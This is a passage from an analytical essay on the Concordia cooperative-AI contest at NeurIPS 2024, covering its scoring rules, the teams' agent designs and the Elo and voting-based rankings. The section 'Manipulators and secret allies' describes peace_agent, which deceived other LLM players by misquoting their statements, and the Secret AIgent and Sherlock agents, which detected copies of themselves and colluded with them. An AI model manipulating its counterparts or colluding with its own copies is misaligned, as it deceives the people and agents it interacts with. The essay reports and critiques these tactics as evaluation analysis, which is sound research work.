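The organisers decided in advance which behaviour counts as cooperative and counted the players who showed it, so that they could avoid comparing one person's welfare with another's. Adding up how well everybody does would require a common unit, and it is unclear how anyone could establish whether Joan's annoyance at a long walk to the pub outweighs Dev's pleasure in the better beer. Measuring welfare in coins only hides the difficulty, since 10 coins may matter more to a worker with three children than to one who lives alone. Smith and colleagues cite decades of work on this problem by economists and philosophers,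 including John Harsanyi and Amartya Sen.

This means someone has to make the difficult judgement earlier, when labelling the strategies. Striking and working are natural labels, but prices do not divide naturally into two categories. Suppose a merchant has paid 2 coins for an apple that the buyer can resell for 5. Any price in between leaves both better off, with a combined gain of 3 coins. At 3.50, each gains 1.50. At 4.90, the seller gains 2.90 and the buyer 0.10. If the label records only whether they made a deal, both sales count as equally cooperative.

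Individual return does distinguish the two sales, but in favour of the harder bargain. If the joint gain is $g$ and the focal agent's part of it is $\theta$, its return is

$$r = \theta g$$

An agent can raise $r$ by finding a more valuable deal, which increases $g$, or by bargaining harder at its partner's expense, which increases $\theta$. The risk that the partner will walk away limits the second approach, but a gullible partner may stay. The organisers' description of the negotiation tag also leans towards self-interest, since it refers to achieving the best outcome "possible for themselves" through communication.

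A log from the contest shows the opposite case. An agent playing a merchant called Maeve says she paid 2 coins each for some bruised apples, but she asks 1.50 each and then comes down to 1.25. If that is true, she would lose money on every apple. The language model that summarised her behaviour for Smith and colleagues still credited her with adaptability, patience and cooperative intent. Maeve may have been bluffing about what she paid, and old apples may be worth selling at a loss. If neither explanation holds, the behaviour that the model described as cooperative was a poor result by the standard of individual return.

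By counting only the focal agent's returns, the organisers avoided comparing its character's welfare with that of the other players, but in resident mode they probably still compared welfare among the agent's own characters. In that mode, copies of the agent play several people, perhaps one who strikes and another who freeloads. Any single score for the agent has to combine their returns, and averaging them treats a coin as worth the same to each.

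Entrants could reasonably have expected a different kind of score. According to the NeurIPS abstract for the competition, scores would depend on skilful cooperation, and CBMM's notice invited people to build "prosocial agents", which suggests agents that give weight to others' results. In the survey after the contest, participants reported that the evaluation metrics sometimes clashed with intuitive ideas of cooperation. The mismatch also affects the foundation's aim of learning which designs lead to more cooperation, because ranking agents by returns mainly shows which designs earn more.

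Smith and colleagues offer some evidence that the two go together. They had a language model rate the agents from 1 to 5 on ten traits, including fairness, empathy and aggressiveness, and found that the ratings correlated with higher returns. This supports the assumption on average, but the support is limited. A capable agent may both write considerate messages and earn more without one causing the other, and a language model may give high marks for a polite tone. A more direct test would record every player's return in each run, then check whether the ranking changes when it is based on the group's total or the return of the worst-off player. This would bring back the comparison of welfare that the organisers wanted to avoid, but only as a check.

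### Partners who offer nothing to gain

The assumption is also harder to defend for some of the 14 held-out scenarios. Smith and colleagues first write that they guaranteed cooperation-eliciting situations and cooperation-oriented partners in both phases of the contest, but later say that only most of the combinations had these properties. They deliberately included non-cooperative partners in some scenarios in the final evaluation to see whether agents could recognise when there was no opportunity to cooperate.

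This is worth testing, but a good score in these scenarios is evidence of caution. At the mill, a focal agent among four workers who never strike earns 50 coins if it works and 40 if it strikes alone. Individual return is a better guide here than a simple count of strikers. That count would rise from none to one in five when the agent strikes alone and loses a day's pay, unless the word "jointly" in the protocol excludes a striker whom nobody joins.

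Smith and colleagues also say the test scenarios contained many opportunities to exploit irrational behaviour, which they describe as covering both vulnerability to others and an agent's own poor decisions. They had told entrants to build agents that find and carry out cooperative strategies while minimising irrational losses. Individual return alone could reward an agent that cheats a naive partner just as well as one that protects itself from a cheat, though only the second follows this instruction.

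At least one team designed its agent for the second possibility. The team describes the contest as a "zero-sum competitive environment", where any gain for one player is a loss for another, and explains that its agent, peace_agent, manipulated the other players by echoing and altering what they had said. The team may have misunderstood the task, since every substrate offers some joint gain. But this strategy would probably have scored poorly under a rule that reliably measured cooperation. Scoring by individual returns penalizes it only when the other players notice the manipulation and respond.

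## The agents that teams entered

The organisers restricted which language model an agent could use, how many calls it could make to the model and what outside help it could use, but they did not restrict its strategy. So one team could enter a manipulator like peace_agent while another entered an agent with an "empathy module".

According to *Taehun Cha Wins the First Place from Concordia Contest @ Neurips 2024*, a notice from the winner's laboratory, the 197 participants made all 878 submission attempts in the development phase, an average of four to five each. Teams submitted through Codabench, a website that runs contest entries and displays their scores. The daily limit allowed each team about 60 attempts, but the 25 final teams would have averaged only 35 each even if they had made every attempt.

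Small teams could do well. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists one member for each of the three winning agents. It lists two for super_agent and three for Megamind, which both received honourable mentions.

### What a team could change

Smith and colleagues write a focal agent's strategy as

$$\pi \equiv \mathrm{LLM}(f(o))$$

Here $o$ is the text that the agent observes, $f$ is the scaffold, the only part that teams wrote, and LLM is the language model, which gives a probability for each possible reply. The formula shows one call to the model, but an agent can make several. If it first has the model guess what the other players want and then has it choose an action, its strategy becomes

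$$\pi = \mathrm{LLM}(f_2(o, \mathrm{LLM}(f_1(o))))$$

where $f_1$ writes the prompt for the guess and $f_2$ combines the guess with the observation in a new prompt. If the guess is wrong, the model chooses its action on the basis of a mistake.

A scaffold can also do arithmetic and enforce rules in ordinary code. A rule rejecting any price below what the seller paid, for example, would have stopped Maeve, the merchant who lowered her price to 1.25 coins for apples she said had cost her 2.

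The organisers capped the number of calls per step and the length of prompts and replies. Smith and colleagues compare the cap on calls to a weight category in sport, and say it made the cost and duration of the evaluation predictable. They do not say how many calls they allowed, but teams had to choose how to use them. For example, if an agent had six calls per step and used one to study each of four other players, it would have two left for planning and acting.

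Agents could not use plug-ins, outside databases or other external services during the evaluation. Each person could join only one team, and the organisers would disqualify entries that overlapped significantly. Each team had to submit a single agent for all five kinds of situation, so it could not enter one agent for haggling and another for leading a strike.

The organisers compared Gemma 2 with other models, including Llama and Mistral models, and chose it because it performed best for its cost. Smith and colleagues also wanted the single model to make the contest accessible to more people. During the evaluation, the shared model and the cap on calls kept richer teams from buying an advantage. Before that, teams could develop their agents however they liked, so a team with more money could run more simulations and test more versions of a prompt.

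Smith and colleagues say they reported results for only one model because of limited computing resources. With 25 entries and 14 held-out scenarios, each model requires 350 combinations before any repeats. Testing whether the scaffolds also worked on two other models would have raised the total to 1,050.

### The designs of the five finalists

Five entries advanced to a final round in which they played with one another. Most published accounts of how the agents work are short statements by the teams, which Smith and colleagues include in their report. Teams could also present their designs in lightning talks scheduled for the NeurIPS session (Smith, *Competition Overview and Invited Team Talks*). The examples below use invented numbers to show how each design might work.

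Cha's winning agent, taehun_cgcal, looked for common ground among the other agents and considered the expected profit of each action. Suppose Ines gets 10 points from an evening with her friends at the station pub, 6 from one with them at the river pub, and nothing from sitting alone. Her three friends will go to the river pub together with probability $p$, and otherwise to the station pub together. Going to the river pub is better for her when

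$$6p > 10(1-p)$$

so when $p$ is above 62.5%. If all three friends have talked fondly about last week's evening by the river, the agent can treat this as common ground and raise its estimate of $p$. In this case, understanding the others helps Ines earn more herself.

The two considerations can also conflict. A seller facing a gullible buyer makes the most profit by setting a price just below what the item is worth to the buyer, while seeking common ground would lead to a price somewhere in the middle. Cha describes the agent only briefly and does not say how it decides in such a case, or whether its code calculated a profit or had Gemma 2 estimate one. It is also unclear how much each consideration contributed to the win. Researchers usually test this by removing one part of a system and running it again, which is called an ablation, but Smith and colleagues report none.

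Kulandaivel's fluffyagent_v16 first built a structured description of the world and the other agents from its few observations. It then reasoned about this description using a "trusted-advisor" prompt based on game theory and bounded rationality, the idea that people decide with limited information and time. Finally, a custom component combined everything into the prompt that produced the agent's action.

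The advisor prompt may have helped with a weakness of simple Concordia agents, which is that the model continues a character's story in whatever way seems fitting. If the character is a shy mill worker, the model might have her stay silent at the meeting, whereas an advisor would be more likely to point out that the strike needs one more person.

Yun based hgyun_loss_aversion_agent_v3_plus2 on loss aversion, the finding from behavioural economics that people mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining the same thing. The agent gives each possible action a loss score from 0 to 10 and picks the action with the lowest expected loss. Yun describes the agent as taking risks when it faces a loss and avoiding them when it expects a gain.

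Its behaviour depends on what counts as a loss. In the mill example, a worker earns 50 coins in a week without a strike. Striking can reduce this to 40, while working never brings it below 50. If only a drop below 50 counts as a loss, the agent will never strike. If missing out on a better result also counts, working costs the agent 14 coins when exactly two others strike, because it earns 50 instead of 64. In every other case, striking costs it 10 coins. With $q$ again as the probability that exactly two others strike, striking has the lower expected loss when

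$$10(1-q) < 14q$$

so when $q$ is above about 42%. This is the same threshold as for a worker who simply maximises earnings. Depending on how Gemma 2 understands the word "loss", the design can therefore make the agent extremely cautious or change nothing at all.

Megamind's team observed that no single strategy suits every interaction. They called their design a mixture of experts, which usually means a neural network with specialised parts, but Megamind's experts are personalities. The agent looks at what has happened so far, selects the personality best suited to countering its opponents, and then acts, considering both immediate reward and long-term performance.

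This should help an agent that meets stubborn partners in one scenario and generous ones in the next. But it has to work out what kind of partners it has early, when it has seen little of them, and changing personality makes it harder for them to predict. If Ines is accommodating on Monday and ruthless on Wednesday, her friends will find it hard to know whether to rely on her on Friday.

The agent super_agent, by Sneheel Sarangi and Chetan Talele, imitated a rational human thinker. It considered each other player's persona and state of mind, then used a fixed risk-averse strategy, adapted to the scenario, to decide what to say and do.

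At least two other teams built cautious agents. One, larg_best_option_agent, chose actions that fit its goals while reducing or avoiding risk. Another, Soft Negotiator, tried to minimise its worst-case loss while maximising what others gained. The organisers had told entrants to minimise irrational losses, so caution made sense, but it can also prevent cooperation, as the Stag Hunt shows. Suppose two hunters get 4 points each if they hunt the stag together, while a hunter who hunts a hare always gets 3 and one who hunts the stag alone gets 0. A hunter who maximises average points will hunt the stag if the partner is more than 75% likely to join. A hunter who looks only at the worst case will always hunt the hare, so two such hunters will get 3 points each when they could have had 4.

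### Other ways of reading a situation

Several teams built agents that analysed the situation or the other players before acting.

| Agent | What the scaffold added, according to its team |
|---|---|
| Synthetic_tom | Inferred others' goals, beliefs and likely actions, and worked out the rules of the game, including payoffs |
| Alepruz | Predicted the consequences of actions before choosing one |
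| scott_code_agent_v7_35 | Scored actions with a formula in Python, and kept notes on agreements and relationships |
| J7_se7en | Answered layers of questions about itself, its emotions, its social standing, the group and the risks |
| Omniscient Narrative Agent | Treated the scenario as a story and took the view of an all-knowing narrator |
| GEM_NegotiatorReputationFinal | Tracked reputations and used principles from negotiation and the management of shared resources |
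| suCCess | Separated role-playing, perception and reasoning into a tree of components |

These designs relied on Gemma 2 to different degrees. The Python formula in scott_code_agent_v7_35 did some of the arithmetic for the model. The team describes the agent's decisions as "myopic", meaning that they concerned only the immediate step, though the notes on agreements may have made up for this. GEM_NegotiatorReputationFinal depended more on what the model had learned in training, because the model had to recognise when to apply the principles it was instructed to follow. Its team drew these from Chris Voss, a former FBI hostage negotiator, and Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared fisheries and pastures.

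Smith and colleagues sorted the designs into four types: socially intelligent and strategic, cooperative and collaborative, architecture-focused, and risk- and value-driven. The types overlap. For example, super_agent studied other players' minds and also avoided risk. The socially intelligent type includes agents that infer other players' goals as well as agents that manipulate those players.

The teams' descriptions of their agents are better evidence of what the teams intended than of what the agents did. Smith and colleagues had a language model summarise each agent's strategy from its code and judge whether the agent's logs matched that summary. They found inconsistencies between intended and observed behaviour, and some agents got distracted from their task or lost track of their goals. They often attributed such failures to the underlying language model.

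### Manipulators and secret allies

The team behind peace_agent wanted to exploit a weakness in how language models use the text in their prompts. Suppose a buyer offers 1 coin for an apple, and the seller replies, "I'm glad we agree on one and a half, as you suggested." The buyer's agent then has two conflicting statements in its memory. A human buyer would probably object at once, but if one of the agent's components retrieves only the seller's statement, the model may continue as though the buyer had offered 1.50.

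All entries ran on Gemma 2, and the background players probably did too, so a trick that worked on one player had a good chance of working on the rest. Knowing the model's weaknesses was therefore more useful than it would have been against players running on different models, where a team would have needed tricks that worked on all of them.

No agent in the published rankings is called peace_agent, so the team presumably submitted it under another name. Its placing is therefore unknown, and the entry is evidence that a team saw manipulation as a promising strategy, but not that the scoring rewarded it.

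Another team, Secret AIgent, took a baseline agent and gave the model background on game theory, along with personality traits. The team had optimised these traits by evolutionary search, which tries many variants, keeps the best and alters them further. The team also added a mechanism to detect clones, so that copies of the agent could cooperate with one another.

At the mill, such a mechanism could be very effective in resident mode. Once the three copies recognise one another, they can count on enough strikers to get the raise without persuading anyone else or judging whether a stranger will keep a promise.

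The agent Sherlock used a similar idea. It looked for other Sherlock agents, which its team called colluders. It had separate strategies for resident mode, where it expected to find them, and visitor mode, where it did not.

The rules that Smith and colleagues list do not forbid an agent from recognising copies of itself and cooperating with them. The ban on overlapping entries made it harder for two teams to share a recognition signal, but it did not apply to copies of one entry. Such cooperation benefits both copies, but in a group of strangers, an agent that cooperates only with its copies behaves like a member of a clique. This is far from what CBMM's call for entries requested, which was agents that could cooperate "in groups that also contain strangers".

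CBMM's notice also described the task as role-playing a person, and Secret AIgent departed from this too. The team selected traits that produced good results and added them to each character's existing personality. If a character's backstory makes her timid and the added traits make her bold, the model has to reconcile the two. The agent plays its assigned character less faithfully the more it follows the added traits instead of the backstory.

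Separate results for the two modes could show how much an agent depends on its copies. A clone detector should improve results in resident mode and have no effect in visitor mode, where the submitted agent has no copies to find. A large gap between the modes would be a reason to look at the code, though it would not prove that the agent used a clone detector, since copies of any agent behave alike.

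### What the teams reported

Twenty of the 25 final teams answered the organisers' survey. All 20 studied logs or replays to find faults, 16 also used Codabench submissions for this, and 12 analysed performance statistics. Eighteen checked their ideas by running small experiments or simulations, and 16 did so by testing their agents against baselines. Twelve said they relied on intuition or educated guesses, usually together with other methods.

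Smith and colleagues analysed the sentiment of free-text answers and counted 14 teams that were short of computing resources and six that had enough. These counts are less certain than answers to a direct question would have been. Participants complained of incomplete logs, limits on the graphics processors they could rent from Google's cloud service, and difficulty reproducing the official evaluation on their own machines. A team that could not reproduce the evaluation had to wait for its daily submission to get a reliable score.

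The evaluation model changed during the contest, which made progress harder to measure. If an agent scored 0.40 on Monday, the model changed on Tuesday, and the agent scored 0.45 with a new component on Wednesday, its team could not tell whether the component had helped. To find out, the team had to resubmit the old version, which used up another day.

Some teams tested their scaffolds on other models, such as Gemma models with 7 and 27 billion parameters. Smith and colleagues do not publish the results, which could have given a first indication of whether scaffolds that helped one model also helped another.

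Teams watched the leaderboard and adapted to what seemed to be working. Many tried to guess their rivals' methods from the names of their agents, and a few disguised their own agents' names. For example, two entries in the final evaluation were named after what appears to be the same main idea, hgyun_loss_aversion_agent and dinesh_agent_v8_loss_aversion_v9_6_1. The two teams may have had the idea independently, but one could also have borrowed it from the other. Because teams could borrow ideas this way, several similar entries are weaker evidence for a design than they would be if the teams had worked in isolation. Rankings also changed often, which led several teams to aim for consistent scores over occasional high ones.

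Smith and colleagues then correlated the teams' ratings of their own skills with their final ranks. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and because the best rank is 1, a negative value means that teams with higher ratings tended to do better.

| Self-reported skill | Correlation with final rank |
|---|---|
| Open-source codebases | −0.95 |
| Coding and programming | −0.81 |
| Academic research | −0.32 |
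| Machine learning | −0.10 |
| Game theory | +0.20 |
| Working with language models | +0.48 |

At face value, a team's experience with open-source code almost determined its rank, while teams with more experience with language models tended to do worse. Coding skill plausibly helped, since participants had to work with an unfamiliar library and a buggy tutorial.

But −0.95 is suspiciously strong. It would mean that a team's rating of one skill accounted for about 90% of the variation in rank (0.95 squared), in a contest where many agents finished close together. Smith and colleagues may have correlated the average rank at each skill level, which would hide the differences between teams with the same rating. It's also possible that few teams answered the question. With only five data points, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.42 to almost −1.

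The weaker correlations are uncertain even with all 20 teams. The interval for machine learning would then run from about −0.52 to 0.36, so the skill could have helped, hurt or made no difference. Teams also answered after the contest, so those that knew they had done well may have rated their skills more generously.

Smith and colleagues also report that teams that tried alternative core ideas before settling on one had an average rank of 10.4, compared with 22.0 for those that did not. They conclude that exploration improves performance. That may be true, but they do not state how many teams were in each group, and a team with more time or computing power could both try more ideas and further refine the one it chose. Teams that spent 11% to 50% of their time on debugging also did better than those that spent at most 10% or more than 75%. But a team whose agent keeps crashing has to spend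 most of its time debugging, so a poor agent may cause heavy debugging rather than result from it.

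## The rankings and how stable they were

The organisers evaluated the final submissions in two stages. They first ran all 25 entries and their baseline, rational_agent, on the held-out scenarios with background players. The five best entries and the baseline then played with one another in a cross-play final, which decided who won.

Megamind led the first stage and finished last in the final, below a baseline it had beaten comfortably. Cha's taehun_cgcal rose from fourth place to first.

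### From results to ratings

The organisers ranked the entries mainly by Elo ratings, a system invented for chess, rather than by the average returns promised in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest*. Smith and colleagues explain that raw scores were not comparable across scenarios because the scenarios had different randomised settings. Elo avoids this problem because it depends only on which of two agents did better. In the first stage, the Elo ranking was close to the ranking by average score.

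If agents $i$ and $j$ have ratings $r_i$ and $r_j$, Elo predicts that $i$ will beat $j$ with probability

$$\hat{p}_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give 50%. In the first stage Megamind had 1588 points and the baseline 1477, so the prediction for Megamind is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(1477 - 1588)/400}} \approx 0.65$$

The entries did not play one another in the first stage, so a win presumably meant scoring higher than the other agent in the same scenario. If so, Megamind would outscore the baseline in about 65% of comparisons. The rating doesn't show by how much, because a narrow win counts the same as a large one.

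In its classic form, Elo adjusts the ratings after every comparison:

$$\Delta r_i = K(S - \hat{p}_{ij})$$

$S$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ is a constant, usually 16 or 32, so when two equally rated agents meet, the winner takes 8 or 16 points from the loser. Yun's loss-aversion agent took the last qualifying spot for the final with 1562 points, 4 more than larg_best_option_agent, and went on to finish third. Smith and colleagues do not give their value of $K$ or say whether they updated the ratings in this way. If they did, one different result could have kept Yun's agent out of the final.

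The gaps at the top were also small. Megamind led fifth place by 26 Elo points, which corresponds to winning 54% of comparisons. Distinguishing that from a coin toss takes roughly 700 independent comparisons, or about 50 runs of each of the 14 held-out scenarios. Smith and colleagues do not report how many runs they made, but warn that Elo is sensitive to noise when agents' ratings are close. The order of the top five in the first stage is therefore weak evidence of which agent was best.

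### Megamind's fall

The organisers computed separate ratings for the final. Ratings average 1500 in both stages, so a rating shows how an agent did relative to the others in that stage. For example, taehun_cgcal had 1564 points in the first stage and 1561 in the final, but the 1561 is the better result because most of the weaker entries were gone. The adjusted column below shows each first-stage rating minus 56 points, which makes the six finalists' first-stage ratings average 1500 as well.

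| Agent | First stage | First stage, adjusted | Final | Change from adjusted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megamind | 1588 (1st) | 1532 | 1433 (6th) | −99 |
| fluffyagent_v16 | 1577 (2nd) | 1521 | 1538 (2nd) | +17 |
| super_agent | 1566 (3rd) | 1510 | 1476 (4th) | −34 |
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 (4th) | 1508 | 1561 (1st) | +53 |
| Yun's loss-aversion agent | 1562 (5th) | 1506 | 1533 (3rd) | +27 |
| rational_agent (baseline) | 1477 (16th) | 1421 | 1459 (5th) | +38 |

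By the first-stage ratings, Megamind should have beaten taehun_cgcal in 53% of comparisons. By the final's ratings, it would win only 32%.

One possible reason is the change of partners. Megamind picked a personality to counter each opponent, which should be easiest when the opponent keeps behaving the same way. The background players in the first stage followed fixed patterns, but the other entries in the final were also studying their partners and adjusting to them. For example, by the time Megamind had classified taehun_cgcal as accommodating, taehun_cgcal might have revised its assessment of what the two had in common.

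In the first stage's resident mode, an agent could benefit from working well with copies of itself. It would lose much of this advantage in a final among different teams' agents, though Smith and colleagues do not say how many copies of each finalist took part in a simulation.

Luck could also explain much of the reversal. The agent that comes first out of 26 in a noisy test has probably had some good luck, and it is unlikely to have as much the next time. The same applies to the other finalists, which the organisers picked for their high ratings, but not to the baseline, which was in the final regardless of its rating. The five entries' average lead over the baseline shrank from 94 points to 49 in the final, as we would expect if luck had helped them qualify. New partners could also have caused this by making the entries' strategies less effective.

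The role of luck is hard to judge without knowing how many runs the final had. Megamind's first-stage rating predicts that it would win 55% of its comparisons with the other five agents, while its rating in the final corresponds to 39%. If the organisers ran 14 scenarios once for each finalist, Megamind had 70 comparisons. If these were all independent, the standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) would be about 6 percentage points, and luck alone would be an unlikely explanation for the drop. But one disastrous run can make Megamind lose to all five other agents. If only the 14 runs were independent, the standard error would be about 13 points, and luck could easily explain the drop.

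The partners and the runs changed at the same time, so the published ratings do not show the effect of each separately. Smith and colleagues do not publish a repeat of the first stage with the same background players and new random draws, which would show how much Megamind's rating varies by chance. They also do not publish results for each pair of finalists, which would show whether Megamind did badly with everyone or only with certain agents.

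Elo itself may have contributed, because it gives each agent one number, which works poorly if an agent is strong against some opponents and weak against others. In rock, paper, scissors, Elo rates all three options equally and predicts a 50% chance for every match, even though rock always beats scissors. *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that when results do not fit a consistent order of strength, long-run ratings depend on how often each pair meets. An agent that reliably outscored weak entries but not strong ones could therefore lead a field of 26 and do badly among the best five.

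### Scenarios as voters

To check the Elo results, Smith and colleagues also ranked the agents with methods from voting theory. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) proposed treating each task as a voter that ranks the agents by how well they did in it. A voting rule then combines these rankings, so scores in Haggling don't have to be compared with scores in State Formation.

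The difficulty is that votes can go round in a circle. Suppose three agents, A, B and C, each play nine scenarios. A does better than B in six of them, B does better than C in seven, and C does better than A in five. The margins are therefore 3 votes for A over B, 5 for B over C, and 1 for C over A. The methods deal with this circle differently:

| Method | How it works | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
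| Elo | Computes ratings from all wins and losses | A and B about equal, with 10 wins each, ahead of C with 7 |
| Copeland | Gives an agent a point for each rival it beats in a majority of votes, and half a point for a tie | All three tie with one point |
| Ranked Pairs | Accepts the majorities from largest to smallest, skipping any that would complete a circle | A, B, C |
| Iterative Maximal Lotteries | Finds the mix of agents that no other agent or mix would beat on balance, removes those agents and repeats | A, C, B |

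Iterative Maximal Lotteries gives each agent a probability of being drawn at random, chosen so that no rival would, on average, win more votes than it loses against the agent drawn. In the example, these probabilities are 5/9 for A, 3/9 for C and 1/9 for B. C comes ahead of B because it beats A, the agent most likely to be drawn. If one agent beats all the others, it gets a probability of 1 and takes first place alone.

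In the final, the voting methods and Elo all ranked taehun_cgcal first, fluffyagent_v16 second and Yun's agent third. The Copeland scores run from 5 down to 0 without a tie, so each finalist beat all those ranked below it.

The three voting methods put Megamind fourth, ahead of super_agent and the baseline, so it finished last only by Elo. Its fall from first place is not an artefact of Elo, but its position below the baseline may be. The Ranked Pairs scores also show how close the bottom places were. As Lanctot and colleagues define it, an agent's score is the sum of its margins over the agents below it and the margins among those agents. The baseline has 0, super_agent 11 and Megamind 15, so Megamind's margins over the other two total only 4 votes. An Elo rating depends on every win and loss, so heavy losses to the top three could outweigh such narrow wins.

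### A different final under different rules

The first-stage ranking is less settled. Smith and colleagues published four alternative rankings. One uses an experimental method called Evaluation without Aggregation, which holds a separate election for each run instead of averaging the runs first. The table gives the places of several leading entries and the baseline, with "=" for a tie.

| Agent | Elo | Copeland | Iterative Maximal Lotteries | "Ranked Pairs" | Without aggregation |
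|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megamind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1= | 2= |
| fluffyagent_v16 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| super_agent | 3 | 6 | 2 | 1= | 4= |
| taehun_cgcal | 4 | 2= | 4 | 8 | 13 |
| Yun's loss-aversion agent | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4= |
| larg_best_option_agent | 6 | 7= | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| xaurish_v2v_agent | 7 | 2= | 3 | 6= | 9 |
| Synthetic_tom | 10 | 9 | 9 | 6= | 2= |
| rational_agent (baseline) | 16 | 14= | 15= | 14 | 16= |

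Only Megamind and fluffyagent_v16 are in the top five by every method. If the organisers had picked the finalists by Iterative Maximal Lotteries or Copeland (the two right-hand columns), taehun_cgcal would not have reached the final, which it won. Iterative Maximal Lotteries would also have excluded Yun's agent, and Copeland would also have excluded super_agent. Both methods would have included xaurish_v2v_agent, which never played the other leaders.

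Iterative Maximal Lotteries ranks super_agent second and Copeland ranks it sixth because of a circle of wins and losses. According to the lottery scores, super_agent, taehun_cgcal and xaurish_v2v_agent each beat one of the other two and lost to the other. Iterative Maximal Lotteries places all three directly below Megamind. It ranks fluffyagent_v16 and Yun's agent lower, even though the Copeland scores imply that both beat super_agent. Copeland counts those two defeats like any others, which moves super_agent down to sixth.

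taehun_cgcal's 13th place may come from the difference between averages and single runs. An agent that scores 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 in three runs has a better average than one that scores 0.4 each time, but it loses two of the runs. If taehun_cgcal had a few excellent runs and many ordinary ones, it would rank well by Copeland and badly without aggregation. Confirming this would require the scores from each run.

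Lanctot and colleagues compared Elo with Copeland and some simpler voting rules on 31,049 human games of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and break them. They did not test Ranked Pairs or maximal lotteries. They ranked the players on most of the games and counted how often the ranking got the order of two players wrong in the rest. Copeland made the fewest errors, significantly fewer than Elo. Diplomacy is a mixed-motive game like the contest's situations, so this is some reason to prefer the Copeland ranking, which put taehun_cgcal joint second, to the Elo ranking, although the organisers had far fewer games to work with.

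In *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot (2026) compared how quickly ranking methods approach the true ranking of agents as results come in. Using synthetic data and results from Atari-playing agents, he found Elo consistently reliable in practice, despite its known theoretical faults. He also notes that comparing agents accurately can take many samples when a task has random outcomes. On this evidence, Elo was a reasonable choice for the contest, and more runs might have improved the ranking more than a different formula would have.

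Elo is particularly vulnerable to near-copies of an agent. Lanctot and colleagues describe three agents in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. When the field contains ten copies of B, Elo predicts that A will beat C only 63% of the time. Ranked Pairs and maximal lotteries are designed so that such copies do not change who wins, but Copeland does not guarantee this. The contest's ban on overlapping entries gave only partial protection, because agents that merely perform alike can also distort Elo ratings.

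Each of these methods produces a single ranking across all scenarios, so it can hide an agent that is best in one kind of situation. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) reports that on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, GPT-5 beats every other model when the votes from all prompts are combined, but for some individual prompts it is not among the agents that a maximal lottery would draw. Megamind could likewise have led the first stage without being the best haggler or strike organiser. The published rankings do not show which agent came first in each substrate.

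### Errors in the published rankings

The final had five entries plus a baseline agent, although Smith and colleagues give the number of finalists as five in some places and six in others. Their results for the final list six names, but one is the baseline, rational_agent, and larg_best_option_agent, which was sixth after the first stage, is missing. A count of five also fits the three winners and two honourable mentions that the Cooperative AI Foundation announced.

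They also state that taehun_cgcal was never among the top five in the first stage, but the same sentence gives its Elo rank as fourth. It was also in the top five by Copeland and Iterative Maximal Lotteries. It was outside the top five only in the ranking labelled Ranked Pairs and the one without aggregation.

The Ranked Pairs label is probably wrong for the first stage. Copeland splits one point between each pair of agents, so its scores for 26 agents add up to 325, the number of pairs. The scores labelled Ranked Pairs also add up to 325, and they include half points, with 2.5 for the last agent. Sums of vote margins would normally be whole numbers, with 0 for the last agent, as they are in the final. The organisers may have applied Copeland to a different set of comparisons, such as individual runs. If so, they have not published a true Ranked Pairs ranking of all the entries. Ranked Pairs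 would put Megamind alone in first place on the votes behind their Copeland ranking, because Megamind beat all 25 other agents and the method always ranks such an agent first.

Without aggregation, fluffyagent_v16 scored 9.33 and shared the top level with four other agents: Megamind, Synthetic_tom, super_agent and Yun's agent. Smith and colleagues nevertheless call it the "sole winner". In these scores, the whole number is the level and the fraction is the probability of being drawn in a lottery over the agents at that level, so fluffyagent_v16 would be picked only a third of the time.

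The paper also presents a combined Elo rating as support for the result of the final. In it, taehun_cgcal leads with 1546 points, Megamind is fifth with 1475 and the baseline is last with 1443. The paper describes the rating in one place as combining the final with the development phase and in another as combining the final with the evaluation phase. Either way, the rating includes the final's own results, so it does not independently confirm that taehun_cgcal was the best agent.

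## What the scores showed and how far they can be trusted

Elo ratings and votes only compare the entries with each other, so they would be the same if every agent had done twice as well. For an absolute measure, Smith and colleagues used their rescaled scores, where 0 is the theoretical minimum for a scenario and 1 is the maximum. The average agent scored 0.426 on the held-out scenarios.

### A low average with wide differences

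The average has a standard error of 0.005, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.416 to 0.436. This precision applies only to the 14 scenarios that the organisers used. The agents did fairly poorly in most of them, but in several they averaged more than half of the theoretical maximum, and in one they came close to 90%. Suppose the 14 scenario averages had a standard deviation of 0.2. If the organisers had drawn the scenarios at random from all situations of this kind, the standard error of the overall average would be

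$$\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{14}} \approx 0.053$$

or about ten times the published figure. Fourteen other situations could then easily have produced an average of 0.35 or 0.50.

Smith and colleagues conclude that the average leaves considerable room for progress. It is hard to say how much, because an agent that cooperates cannot always reach the theoretical maximum. They report no scores for human players or for a program that played each scenario perfectly. Either would help show how much of the missing 0.574 an agent could have gained.

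Some low scores may have technical causes. When a run produced a score of minus infinity, the organisers replaced it with the scenario's minimum, but they don't explain how such scores arose. If crashes or unusable replies caused them, a software fault lowered the average as much as a complete failure to cooperate would.

### Which skills cost points

To find out what made some scenarios harder, the organisers used the tags they had assigned before the contest, such as persuasion and negotiation. They fitted a regression, a formula that estimates how much each tag raises or lowers the expected score. Because the scores lie between 0 and 1, they chose a beta regression, which never predicts a score outside that range. In simplified form, it is

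$$\log\frac{\mu_{is}}{1-\mu_{is}} = \alpha + \sum_k (\beta_k + b_{ik})\,x_{sk}$$

Here $\mu_{is}$ is the expected score of agent $i$ in scenario $s$, and $x_{sk}$ is 1 if the scenario has tag $k$ and 0 otherwise. The tag's effect on the average agent is $\beta_k$, and $b_{ik}$ is the difference between its effect on agent $i$ and that average. The left side is the log-odds of the expected score, so the same $\beta_k$ changes the expected score more in the middle of the scale than near its ends. A tag with $\beta_k = -0.6$ lowers an expected score of 0.50 to 0.35, but lowers an expected score of 0.90 only to 0.83.

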